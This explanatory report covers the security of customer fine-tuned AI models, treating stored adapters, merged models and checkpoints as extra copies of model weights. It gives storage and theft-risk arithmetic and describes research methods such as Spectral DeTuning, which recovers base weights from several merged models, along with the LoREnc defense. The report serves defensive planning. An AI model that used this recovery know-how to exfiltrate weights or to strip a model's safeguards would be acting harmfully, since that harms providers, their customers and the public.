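# Customer fine-tuned models as additional stored copies of AI model weights

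## What customer fine-tuning stores and why the number of copies matters

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples so that it does one kind of work better, such as answering support questions in a company's own manner or sorting documents into a company's own categories. Several AI providers sell it as a service. The customer supplies the examples, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer then sends requests to the new version over the internet. With a closed model, the customer never receives the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, places fine-tuning access between ordinary access through an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model) and release of the model for anyone to download.

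A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numerical parameters that represent a model's knowledge. Anyone who has all of them can run the model without its developer. The provider stores weights as files, and each fine-tuning job adds new files alongside those of the base model, the original from which the provider makes customer versions. A weight artifact is any such stored file, whether it holds a full set of weights or only part of one.

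### One job, from upload to deployment

Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, the guide to fine-tuning on its Foundry cloud platform, describes a typical job. The customer first prepares a text file of example conversations, each with the answer the model should have given. The minimum is ten examples, though Microsoft recommends hundreds or thousands for a good result. The customer then picks a base model and uploads the file. At this point, the only weights involved are the base model's.

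Full fine-tuning may change any weight in the model and produces a full fine-tune, a complete set of weights as large as the base. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead freezes the base weights and trains much smaller tables of numbers, which the software adds to the base weights when the model runs. These tables make up the LoRA adapter, a small file that works only with the base model. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, notes that several adapters can share one copy of the original model, whereas full fine-tuning would leave a complete set of weights for every task. Microsoft uses LoRA, while Snowflake's *Cortex Training*, a newer service for customizing publicly available models, offers a choice between LoRA and full-parameter training, so full fine-tunes are still a current product.

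A provider can keep an adapter separate or add it to the base weights once and save the result as a merged model. According to Raschka, separate adapters are convenient when one server supports several tasks, while merging removes some extra computation for a fixed task but creates a new combined file. The merged model takes up as much space as the base model and can run without it.

For security, it helps to distinguish standalone copies, which are weight artifacts that someone can run with no other weight file. The base model, a full fine-tune and a merged model are standalone copies. Adapters and weight deltas are not standalone. A weight delta is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the base weights. A provider could store the delta instead of the full fine-tune and add it to the base weights when a customer needs the model.

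A fine-tuning job usually leaves behind more than the finished model. Training usually runs through the examples several times, and each complete pass is called an epoch. Microsoft's service saves a checkpoint, a saved state of the model, at the end of every epoch and leaves the customer with the three most recent when the job finishes. A customer who pauses a job midway also gets a checkpoint. Keeping several is useful because a model can start to memorize its examples in the last epochs, in which case an earlier version may work better. Microsoft calls a checkpoint "a fully functional version of a model", which the customer can deploy or train further. That description would fit either a merged model or an adapter that the service combines with the base model at loading time. The difference matters if the file is stolen, because only a merged model contains the base model's weights.

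A running job also holds gradients (the corrections that training computes for the weights) and optimizer state (running statistics on those corrections). By Raschka's figures, the optimizer state alone takes about 56 GB when the weights take 14 GB. This section, however, is about what remains in storage after the job ends.

To use the new model, the customer creates a deployment, which means the provider loads the model onto servers, where it answers requests. The deployment is separate from the stored model. Microsoft deletes a deployment that has sat idle for long enough but keeps the model, so the customer can deploy it again. The service allows the model itself to be deleted only when no deployment of it exists. The retention period is how long a provider keeps a stored artifact before removing it. Cryptographic erasure removes encrypted data without overwriting it. The provider destroys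 every copy of the key, which makes the data unreadable wherever it is stored.

The table follows a job of three epochs through a service of each type.

| Stage | Service that trains all the weights | Service that trains adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Base model | Base model |
| End of each epoch | Checkpoint holding a complete set of weights | Checkpoint holding an adapter |
| Finished model | Full fine-tune | Adapter, or a merged model if the provider adds it in |
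| Deployment | Full fine-tune in server memory | Base plus adapter, or merged model, in server memory |
| New standalone copies in storage, if the service keeps all three versions | Three | None, or up to three if the provider merges |

Microsoft's cheaper "Global" training tier copies the customer's data and the weights to whichever region has capacity for the job, and customers can copy checkpoints between their own accounts. They can also start a new job from a model they have already fine-tuned, which produces another set of checkpoints. A customer who refines a model every few months can therefore accumulate many versions unless somebody deletes the old ones.

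### Why stolen weights differ from stolen records

Most data theft involves information about people or businesses, and the victim can limit some of the damage. A bank can cancel a stolen card number and a company can reset a stolen password, which makes the thief's copy less valuable. Stolen model weights are a working product, and their owner has no similar way to reduce the value of the thief's copy.

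A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to run it, according to RAND (2024), an American research organization. Producing a frontier model takes enormous computing power, large amounts of data and research know-how; RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model from stolen weights takes computing power, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and knowledge of the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which a thief might work out from the structure of the weights. These prices are two years old, but the argument depends on the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running one. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also argues that a thief can replicate a model's capabilities without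 doing the research behind them.

Stealing the weights also lets a thief get around the provider's safeguards. Some of these run on the provider's machines, where the provider filters requests and answers, watches accounts for misuse and bans the people responsible. They don't apply to a stolen copy running elsewhere. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that companies running a model themselves can restrict what people do with it, but that users who download a model and run it themselves can bypass those safeguards. Other safeguards are part of the weights, because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A stolen copy keeps this training, but the thief can undo it with some further training. *AI Security Priorities* warns that an adversary could strip the safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale.

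Much of the evidence on this point comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats their safeguards as relatively easy to remove. The same should be true of stolen weights, since a file behaves the same way however its holder got it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that theft would pose similar risks, potentially without any of the mitigations of a planned release. A developer that publishes its weights can first test the model's capabilities or filter dangerous material out of the training data, while a developer whose closed model is stolen may have done neither with publication in mind.

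The loss is also permanent. Hosting sites can take down a public copy, which stops casual users, but anybody who has already downloaded the file still has it. A provider can roll out a fix to every user at once when a closed model runs only on its own servers, but it cannot fix a copy on somebody else's disk. The theft may also put the provider's remaining customers at risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, and a stolen customer version would be very closely related to the base model that the provider still sells.

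### Who might try

RAND sorted possible attackers into five categories by their resources. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, describes the range in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, as running from opportunistic, financially driven criminals to highly resourced nation-state operations. The experts RAND interviewed agreed that insiders are a significant risk. They disagreed more about what the strongest state attackers can do, which is unsurprising since most such operations never become public.

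Few leaks or thefts of model weights are publicly documented. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked and could not be recovered, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That may have changed in the autumn of 2026, when intruders twice breached Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), investigators traced the first breach to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, and in the second the intruders reached datasets and "other AI-related data". Inc. Russia's report on the company's November 9 statement lists AI model weights among the compromised data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks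 AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, reports that the intruders in the first breach had in some cases gained access to partially created models. These accounts are second-hand and don't establish whose weights were compromised, but they suggest that ordinary criminals now break into the systems that store such files.

### Two owners, two interests

A customer's fine-tuned model contains the work of two parties, and a theft can hurt either of them or both.

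The provider wants to protect the base weights because they were costly to train and contain the abilities that make the model worth paying for or dangerous to lose. This interest lasts only while the base weights are secret. According to RAND, once a model is publicly available, there is no longer value in securing specific copies of it.

Customers value a fine-tuned model for what it learned from their own data. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the purpose of its fine-tuning service as letting people train models with their own knowledge and evaluate them against their own standards. That is a vendor's description, but customers give similar reasons. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports on the software company C3 AI, whose proprietary programming system does not appear in public training data. When C3 AI let a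 model look up the relevant documents, the model passed 11 percent of an internal coding test. With agents and tools, the best commercial models reached around 60 percent, but each response took about two minutes. A model trained on such a system contains knowledge that outsiders could not get from the base model, so a competitor might want it even if the base model were free.

The provider's and the customer's interests can differ when a fine-tuned model is stolen. Microsoft's list of models open to fine-tuning includes closed ones, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and public ones, such as Meta's Llama 3.3. A thief who takes a full copy of a customer's GPT-4.1 model harms both parties, because he gets a close relative of the secret base model along with whatever the customer taught it. Taking a full copy of a customer's Llama 3.3 model reveals only the customer's secrets, because the base model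 is already public. A thief who takes only the adapter for GPT-4.1 cannot run the model, and the provider's base weights remain secure. The customer may be less safe, since the adapter is the part that came from its data.

A customer's version can also be worse than its base model in some respects. Lorica reports that Thomson Reuters began with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning, and found that the models improved on the target tasks while their other capabilities deteriorated. A thief who took a merged version of such a model would have a copy with somewhat uneven capabilities, but it would still contain most of what the provider paid to develop.

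Fine-tuning can multiply the number of valuable files a provider must secure. If 1,000 customers each run a single job on a service that keeps three versions per job, the provider holds 3,000 customer files and must know which of them are as valuable as the base model. If each file is a standalone copy of a closed model, the provider has 3,000 more copies of its most closely guarded asset to protect. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways around an organization's main defenses. If each file is an adapter, the provider still has only one base model to guard, but the adapters themselves are easier to steal unnoticed. RAND assumes that frontier models, at up to terabytes each, are easier to protect because a thief must move so much data without being detected, and adapters are much smaller.

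## Arithmetic of full copies, adapters and merged models

An adapter's size depends on the shape of the model's weight matrices and on one setting, the rank, that somebody chooses before training.

### The LoRA equation and the size of an adapter

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each layer multiplies lists of numbers by such matrices and passes on the results. A matrix W with d rows and k columns holds d × k numbers.

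Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the paper that introduced the method, hypothesized that the change fine-tuning makes to a matrix is much simpler than the matrix itself. They wrote the fine-tuned matrix W' as

W' = W + BA

The adapter consists of two small tables, B and A. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is much smaller than d or k.

A small example shows how the rank r limits an adapter. Suppose W is a four-by-four matrix and r is 1. B is then a single column, say 1, 2, 0, 1, and A is a single row, say 3, 0, 1, 2. Their product is a four-by-four matrix with rows 3, 0, 1, 2; 6, 0, 2, 4; 0, 0, 0, 0; and 3, 0, 1, 2. The adapter stores eight numbers instead of sixteen, but it can only make changes in which every row is a multiple of A. A higher rank allows a wider range of changes but makes the file larger.

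B holds d × r numbers and A holds r × k, so the adapter holds r(d + k) numbers, compared with dk in the full matrix. The ratio of the two is r/d + r/k, or 2r/d for a square matrix. At a fixed rank, doubling the width of a square matrix halves this ratio, so adapters save proportionally more storage on larger models. An adapter for a square matrix saves no storage once r reaches d/2.

Hu and colleagues tested LoRA on several models, the largest being OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (weights) and a width d of 12,288. They added rank-4 adapters to only two matrices in each layer. In their simplified description, each layer has four d × d matrices and two that are four times as large, for a total of 12d² parameters. The two adapters add 16d parameters, or about 0.011 percent of that total, which is consistent with their statement that LoRA can cut the number of trained parameters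 10,000-fold. The file for one customized model shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. They calculated that 100 customized models would take about 35 TB as full copies and about 354 GB as adapters with one shared base.

Adapters can also be fairly large. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a rank-1 adapter on all the weight matrices of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model has about 3 million parameters. A rank-256 adapter has 0.70 billion, nearly 9 percent of the model. The same article gives the equation as W' = W + γBA, where γ is a constant that scales the adapter's effect. γ adds almost nothing to the file size, but a thief needs it to reproduce the customer's model exactly.

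### An illustrative service with 1,000 customers

A full copy of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, occupies 140 GB. If, for simplicity, every matrix in the model is square with d = 8,192 and has an adapter of rank 16, the adapter has 2 × 16/8,192, or 0.39 percent, as many parameters as the model. Its file, also at 2 bytes per parameter, is about 0.55 GB.

For the service with 1,000 customers and three saved versions for each, full copies take 3,000 × 140 GB, or 420 TB. Adapters take about 1.6 TB, plus 0.14 TB for the one base model they share. These figures are illustrative, and the adapter total varies considerably with rank. AWS's *LoRA*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud service, lists ranks from 8 to 128 and recommends starting with 16.

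| Rank | One adapter | 3,000 adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.27 GB | 0.8 TB |
| 16 | 0.55 GB | 1.6 TB |
| 32 | 1.1 GB | 3.3 TB |
| 64 | 2.2 GB | 6.6 TB |
| 128 | 4.4 GB | 13 TB |
| Full copies, for comparison | 140 GB | 420 TB |

Even at rank 128, the adapters take about one thirty-second of the space.

Not all the matrices in real models are square. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical account of that model family, the 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, but the feed-forward part of each layer widens to 28,672. Two of the attention matrices are much narrower than 8,192 on one side. Applying r(d + k) to all seven large matrices in every layer at rank 16 gives about 207 million numbers, or 0.41 GB. Assuming square matrices overstates the adapter's size by about a third, mainly because the feed-forward matrices are so wide.

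A published file supports the corrected figure. *Llama-3-70b-lora*, an adapter for this model that the user philschmid uploaded to Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), has a 414 MB weight file. The formula also gives 414 MB for rank 16 at two bytes per parameter, although rank 8 at four bytes would give the same size.

The same checkpoint folder also has an 829 MB file of optimizer state, twice the size of the adapter, and a 415 MB file that appears to hold the adapter again in another format. With the adapter, these files come to about 1.66 GB. Keeping all three for 3,000 checkpoints would take about 5 TB, three times the estimate above but far below 420 TB. Neither extra file is big enough to hold the base model, but a provider that counts its adapters by counting customers could miss a second copy in the same folder.

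### Whether an adapter is useless without its base

Whether a thief gains anything from an adapter alone depends on who can get the base model and on whether the provider has already merged the adapter into it.

The claim mostly holds when the base is closed. AWS tells customers that they must load both the base and the adapter to run an unmerged model. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, which documents a widely used way of saving adapters, likewise describes a file that contains only the adapter's parameters. In the equation, the thief knows BA but neither W nor W', and any W would be consistent with what he has. The adapter also has far too few numbers to hold the base in some hidden form. In the Llama example, it has 0.3 percent as many as the matrices it modifies.

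He could add the adapter to another model whose matrices have the same shapes, but training fitted the adapter to one particular W, so the result should usually be poor unless the other model is closely related to the original.

The same applies to a weight delta from full fine-tuning, although it contains as many numbers as the base model unless the provider compresses it.

The adapter file still reveals some facts about a closed model. The dimensions of B and A give d and k for every matrix that has an adapter, and in Hugging Face's format each entry includes the layer number and the matrix's role. For the Llama 3 model, a thief could use these to find the number of layers and the width, and could count about 68 billion of the 70 billion parameters by multiplying d by k for each matrix and adding the results. A provider may regard its model's size and architecture as secrets, and somebody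 who later obtained the weights would need the architecture to run them. Losing this information is minor compared with losing the weights.

Some adapter files do contain pieces of the base model. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains how a user can train chosen layers in full alongside the adapter, in which case the software saves those layers whole. The Hugging Face user laspebro's *hullm-llama-new / adapter_config.json* gives the settings of a rank-16 adapter for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. This adapter saves two complete layers, the one that turns words into numbers and the one that turns numbers back into words. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, these layers hold roughly 2.1 billion numbers, which is 3 percent of the model and ten times the low-rank part of the file. If the base model were closed, someone who stole the adapter file would have slightly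 altered copies of two of its layers but couldn't run the model.

How an adapter is initialized also affects whether it contains part of the base model. By default, A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so neither starts with anything from the base. Hugging Face's *LoRA* describes alternatives that initialize the adapter from the base weights. Any matrix can be split into a sum of rank-1 pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. PiSSA builds the starting adapter from the largest pieces of W. The newer MiCA builds B from the directions of the smallest pieces and keeps it fixed during training, so the saved B comes directly from the base. At rank 16, either method uses 16 of up to 8,192 pieces. That is a small part of the model, but a provider using these methods with a closed base could not claim that its adapters contain none of the base model.

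A leaked adapter that is useless without its closed base model may become usable later. If someone steals the base or the provider publishes it, anyone who kept the adapter can combine the two. Theft of a closed base therefore also exposes the fine-tuned model of every customer whose adapter has already leaked.

The claim is false when the base is openly published. The thief can download the base and add BA to get the customer's whole model. He may not need to do the addition, because Hugging Face's software reads the name of the base from a settings file saved with the adapter, loads that base and attaches the adapter to it. laspebro's settings file, for example, points to a public copy of Llama 3.1. Removing the name from the file would add little protection, because the shapes of the matrices narrow the search to a few public models and the thief can try each one.

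Stealing an adapter for a public model harms the customer as much as stealing the full copy, and takes far less time. At 100 megabits per second, the 140 GB copy in the example takes just over three hours to transfer, and the 0.55 GB adapter about 44 seconds. A provider that chose adapters to protect its closed models, and then applied the same reasoning to customers of its Llama models, would give those customers' most sensitive files the weakest protection.

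After a second round of fine-tuning, the final weights are W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. A thief who adds only the newest adapter, B₂A₂, to the public base W gets a model without the first round of training. To get the final model, he also needs the first adapter or a merged file from the first round. This protects the customer slightly, but only if the provider stores the two rounds in different places, since a thief who can read one folder can usually read the one beside it.

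A merged model is a standalone copy. It holds d × k numbers per matrix regardless of the adapter's rank, and Hugging Face notes that it contains all the base weights.

Training very little does not make a merged file less sensitive. Whether a customer uploads ten examples or ten million, the merged file is 140 GB and consists of the base plus a correction. The correction is also limited by its rank: at rank 16 and a width of 8,192, A maps at least 8,176 independent input directions to zero, and along those directions the merged matrix gives the same output as the base. Real inputs mix all the directions, so the merged model does behave differently from the base, but the file still contains nearly everything the provider paid to train.

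A thief with both the merged file and its adapter can also recover the base model, apart from rounding errors, by subtracting BA from W' to get the original W. Hu and colleagues describe this subtraction as a quick way for a server to switch between tasks. A provider that stores a merged file beside its adapter has therefore in effect stored another copy of the base. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that several merged models can be enough to recover the base even without their adapters.

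A single setting can determine whether a fine-tuning job leaves a standalone merged copy. AWS's guide suggests turning on an option called merge_weights to deploy the model without the extra work of running an adapter. In the example service, a job leaves a 140 GB standalone copy with the option on and a half-gigabyte file with it off.

Merging saves computation but, according to Hu and colleagues, makes it hard to process requests for different customized models together, because each model then has its own weights. Thinking Machines notes that with separate adapters, one server can handle requests from many customers in the same batch. For this reason alone, a provider with thousands of lightly used customer models would probably keep the adapters separate and might merge only for a few heavy users.

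Even for those users, the server doesn't have to write a 140 GB merged model to disk. It can load the base model, add the adapter in memory, answer requests, and subtract the adapter before serving another customer. This is as fast as running a stored merged model. The merged weights are still in the server's memory, but any service that runs adapters also holds the base weights there.

### From the number of copies to the chance of theft

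Suppose that each copy of a closed model has the same chance p of being stolen in a given year. Suppose also that the thefts are independent, so that the theft of one copy makes the theft of another neither more nor less likely. Each copy survives the year with probability 1 − p. All k copies survive with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of losing at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each copy has an independent probability p = 0.1 percent of being stolen, ten copies give a 1 percent chance of at least one theft and 3,000 copies give 95 percent. For k copies, the chance is close to k times p when that product is small, so ten copies are about ten times as risky as one. The chance then levels off as it approaches 100 percent.

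| Yearly chance of theft per copy | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 3,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percent | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.1 percent | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 1 percent | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |

For a closed base, the relevant probability is that at least one copy is stolen, since the first theft gives away the secret and later thefts add little. Nobody has measured p, and the public record of weight theft is too thin to support an estimate. For 3,000 copies, a hundredfold increase in p raises the probability in the table from 3 percent to 95 percent. The 95 percent figure shows how small chances accumulate and is not a forecast.

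The assumption of independence is a bigger problem than the unknown p. A provider is likely to keep its customers' files in one storage system, encrypt them with keys from one key service and give the same administrators access to all of them. A thief who takes over an administrator's account can then read every file at once. Let q be the yearly chance of such a takeover, and let p now stand only for the chance that a thief gets a particular file in some other way. The chance of losing at least one copy becomes

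1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^k

If p is negligible, this is just q and does not depend on k. With q at 0.1 percent, the provider has a 0.1 percent chance of losing its base weights this way, whether the store holds ten merged files or 3,000.

Both assumptions give an average loss of three of the 3,000 files a year. If each file has an independent 0.1 percent annual chance of theft, the losses are spread across years. If all the files are in a shared store with a 0.1 percent annual chance of takeover, nothing is lost in most years and all 3,000 are lost in a rare one. The shared store is much better for the provider of a closed model, which cares mostly about whether any copy gets out. A customer with one file has the same 0.1 percent chance of losing it in both cases. Customers as a group may prefer separate stores, because a single break-in cannot then reach all of their files.

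To estimate the risk of its base weights being stolen, a provider should count the separate access routes to the store of merged models. Suppose there are five: an administrator's account, the training system that writes the files, the deployment system that reads them, a backup in another region, and an account that engineers use to investigate failed jobs. If each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of compromise and gives access to the whole store, the total risk is about 0.5 percent. Deleting 2,900 of the 3,000 files protects the customers whose files are removed, but it doesn't reduce the risk to the base weights, because a thief needs only one of the remaining 100. Removing the backup's separate access lowers that risk to about 0.4 percent.

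Some routes to theft are less well guarded than others, and the worst one can account for most of the total risk. If a hundred copies each have an independent 0.01 percent chance of being stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 1 percent. One forgotten copy on a test machine, with a 5 percent chance of being stolen, raises the total to about 6 percent. A provider would gain more from finding that copy than from deleting half of the others.

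The number of files still matters if customers can export a merged model, or copy it to another account from which somebody can download it, because each customer's login then becomes a separate route to the weights and the independent formula starts to apply again. Many large files also make theft harder to notice. A provider with one closely held base model can treat any unexpected 140 GB transfer as an alarm, but if its deployment system moves merged models of that size all day, one more transfer may look ordinary.

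If each customer's files are encrypted with a separate key, a thief with one key can read only that customer's model. This protects the other customers but does much less to protect the provider's closed base model. Every merged file contains nearly all of the base, so any one key exposes that much of it. With adapters, separate keys protect the customers, and the base needs its own key.

Even a service that uses adapters has more than one copy of the base model to guard, because the provider loads it onto many servers to answer requests and probably keeps backups. Merged models kept in the same store as the base, under the same controls, may add very little to the chance of a leak. The danger is greatest when the provider guards its base model strictly but stores customers' merged models as ordinary customer data, in a system that more people and programs can reach.

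### What each kind of file exposes

The table assumes that the thief has only the file named, except where it states otherwise.

| Weight artifact | Runs alone? | What it exposes of the base | What it exposes of the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes | Everything | Nothing |
| Full fine-tune | Yes | A close relative of the whole model | The whole customer model |
| Merged model | Yes | Nearly everything; the base itself, apart from rounding, if the thief also has the adapter | The whole customer model |
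| LoRA adapter, closed base | No | Matrix shapes, and sometimes whole layers or a sliver of the weights | The learned change, which becomes usable if the base leaks |
| LoRA adapter, public base | No, but the missing part is a free download | Nothing that was secret | The whole customer model |
| Weight delta, closed base | No | Matrix shapes | The learned change, which becomes usable if the base leaks |
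| Weight delta, public base | No, but the missing part is a free download | Nothing that was secret | The whole customer model |
| Checkpoint | Only if it holds a complete set of weights | The same as the kind of file it holds | An earlier or final state of the customer model, sometimes with optimizer state |

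## Experiments on what stolen fine-tuned weights reveal

A thief who has a merged model but not its adapter can't subtract the adapter to recover the base model, because nothing in the file shows which part of each weight came from the customer's training. Horwitz and colleagues found a way to recover the base model using several merged models.

### Recovering the base from several merged models

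Horwitz and colleagues were concerned with safety training, not customer fine-tuning services. Developers often publish only the safety-trained version of a model and assume that nobody can recover the earlier weights. They tested this assumption for models whose last stage of training used LoRA. In their setup, the thief has several merged models that share a base, but no adapters, copy of the base or training data. He doesn't need to run the models.

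Each merged matrix is the same base matrix plus a different low-rank correction:

W'ᵢ = W + Mᵢ, where the rank of Mᵢ is at most r

A thief with one file can't separate the base weights from the low-rank update, because he could subtract any low-rank matrix and call the remainder the base. Several files narrow the choice. Suppose the matrix has four rows and that training changed only row 1 in customer 1's file, row 2 in customer 2's and row 3 in customer 3's. A thief with files 1 and 2 sees that they differ in rows 1 and 2, but can't tell which file has the original of either row. File 3 matches file 2 in row 1 and file 1 in row 2, which identifies the originals. Files 1 and 2 match in row 3, and all three match in row 4, so he has the whole base.

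In a real model, a correction usually alters every number in the matrix, not just a few rows. But a rank-r correction acts in only r directions, so the same reasoning works for directions instead of rows. If the corrections lie in unrelated directions and r is no more than a third of the matrix's shorter side, three merged files are enough in principle to determine the base, apart from rounding errors.

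Horwitz and colleagues' method, Spectral DeTuning, searches for the base weights iteratively. For each layer, it starts with the average of all the merged matrices as a rough estimate of W. It subtracts this estimate from each file's matrix and keeps only the r strongest components of the difference as an estimate of that file's correction. It then removes the estimated corrections and averages what remains to get a better estimate of W, repeating these steps until the estimates stop improving. When the method started with a rank of 1 and raised it gradually, over 95 percent of the layers in Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reached a squared error of 10⁻¹⁶ or less, compared with under 40 percent without the gradual increase.

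The thief doesn't need to know the ranks beforehand. Subtracting one merged matrix from another cancels the base and leaves Mᵢ − Mⱼ, whose rank is at most rᵢ + rⱼ. Doing this for every pair gives the thief enough constraints to estimate each rank, and the estimates were right in all of the hundreds of combinations the researchers tried. If two models come from different bases, their difference has full rank, so a thief who copied merged models without their labels could first group them by base.

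### Experimental results

The researchers used public models so that they could compare each recovered base with the real one. They assembled sets of 15 LoRA models for a vision transformer (a model that classifies images), Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Mistral-7B (a language model with about 7 billion parameters). The Stable Diffusion adapters came from Civitai, a public site where people share them. For Mistral, the researchers trained one set on example conversations, then trained each of those models further on pairs of better and worse answers to make a second set. They ran each test on a random subset of the 15 models and repeated it ten times.

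The researchers measured success with a logarithmic weight error. For each layer, they computed the mean squared difference between the recovered and true weights and took its base-10 logarithm, then averaged the results over all layers. A score one point lower means a typical squared error ten times smaller. A plain average would mostly reflect the worst layers. If one layer has an error of 10⁻⁴ and another 10⁻²⁰, the plain average is 5 × 10⁻⁵, which hides the almost perfect recovery of the second layer, while the logarithmic average is −12. Because a good logarithmic score can hide a few badly recovered layers, the researchers also compared the models' behavior.

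| Source model | Rank | Merged models used | Error of a single fine-tuned model | Error of their average | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 16 | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, conversation stage | 64 | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, preference stage | 64 | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

For Stable Diffusion, the researchers gave the original base model and the recovered one the same prompts and measured how different the images looked. The recovered model's distance from the original was 0.009, compared with 0.514 for a single fine-tuned model and 0.482 for the average of five. Recovering Mistral's weights took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

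The Mistral results were less uniform. After the conversation stage, the similarity between the recovered model's text and the base model's varied widely across the ten repetitions, which suggests that some draws of twelve models worked much better than others. Scores can't be compared between rows of the table. The preference stage has the lowest error, but Horwitz and colleagues needed eight models before the text matched, partly because this training moved the weights so little that even a single fine-tuned model scored −9.9.

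Recovery was harder at higher ranks. With the number of vision models held fixed, the error rose from about −15.7 at rank 8 to −4.8 in one series of tests at rank 32 and −9.6 in another. The matrices in this model are 768 numbers wide, so three files should be enough at rank 32 if the corrections are unrelated. The limit is therefore probably the search algorithm, and a better one might overcome it. A provider that chose high ranks as protection would be relying on nobody finding a better algorithm. Six Stable Diffusion models with ranks from 8 to 100 already gave a fairly good recovery, with an image distance of 0.073.

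### What recovery adds to a single stolen file

The attack needs merged models because adapters contain only the changes that fine-tuning made to the base model. A single merged model already runs by itself, so theft of the first file causes most of the provider's loss. The next four or eleven files only let the attacker recover the base model itself rather than a close variant of it.

The exact base is still useful to a thief. If a customer's training improved the model at one task but damaged its other abilities, as Thomson Reuters found with its own early models, recovering the base restores those abilities. The method also gives the thief an estimate of each customer's learned change as a separate matrix.

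Recovering the base model would not normally give a thief a model without safety training. In the Mistral experiment, LoRA training came last, so undoing it returned the model to its state before that step. A customer of a fine-tuning service starts from a base that the provider has already trained to refuse dangerous requests, so the recovered base has that safety training.

Several merged checkpoints from one fine-tuning job are probably less useful to a thief than the same number of files from different customers. Successive checkpoints share much of their correction, and the method cannot separate the shared part from the base. If each customer's files have their own encryption key, the thief may therefore need several keys to recover the exact base, though one key is still enough to get a working model.

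### Full fine-tunes and defenses since 2024

Horwitz and colleagues left open the case of full fine-tunes, which is the most general and probably the hardest. Full fine-tuning can change a matrix in every direction, so a thief can't rely on a limit on rank to separate the customer's change from the base. The thief can still average the files, but this is much less accurate. In the tests with five LoRA models, averaging cut the typical squared error about fourfold, while Spectral DeTuning cut it by a factor of roughly 10¹¹.

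*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, includes full fine-tunes but addresses the easier problem of working out from the weights which models descend from which. Its method reached an accuracy of 0.9 on 105 image models from five families, some fine-tuned with LoRA and some fully fine-tuned. The method would help a thief sort a large collection of stolen models, but it doesn't reconstruct a missing base model. Recovering the exact base weights from full fine-tunes remains an open problem in this line of work.

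Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defense in 2024. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proposed one for models that run on customers' phones. The method removes the four strongest components from each matrix of the base model and adds them to the adapters of authorized users. The strongest part of each adapter then goes into protected hardware on the phone, and the rest goes into ordinary storage. Anybody who copies the ordinary files gets a broken model. With those files alone, Stable Diffusion produced images without coherent structure, and the older language model GPT-2 repeated meaningless characters. Authorized users got the original performance with less than 1 percent extra computation.

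Ahn and colleagues also ran Spectral DeTuning against the protected files, and the error stayed high even when the attacker had many adapters. The equations suggest this is because every exposed file lacks roughly the same strong components, so the shared matrix that the attack finds lacks them too. Two simpler versions of the protection, one with a random key and one with a key taken only from the adapter, failed against the same attack. These results also partly replicate the attack, since a separate group made it work on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ahn and colleagues described the attack as the state of the art in weight recovery.

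Retraining the damaged model on 100,000 images restored about three-quarters of what it had lost on a score for how well images match their prompts. The researchers claim only that the defense resists attack in practice, without the mathematical guarantee of ordinary encryption, and they assume that the attacker never gets the keys from the protected hardware. They chose this approach because a phone would have to decrypt an entire model into memory to use it. A provider's stored files don't have that problem, so the provider can encrypt every number in a merged model and keep the key in a different system, which protects the files better than removing a few components would.

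### What an adapter reveals without its base

Customers also worry about whether stolen weights reveal the data used to train them. Some experiments analyze the numbers in the adapter file directly, without running the model.

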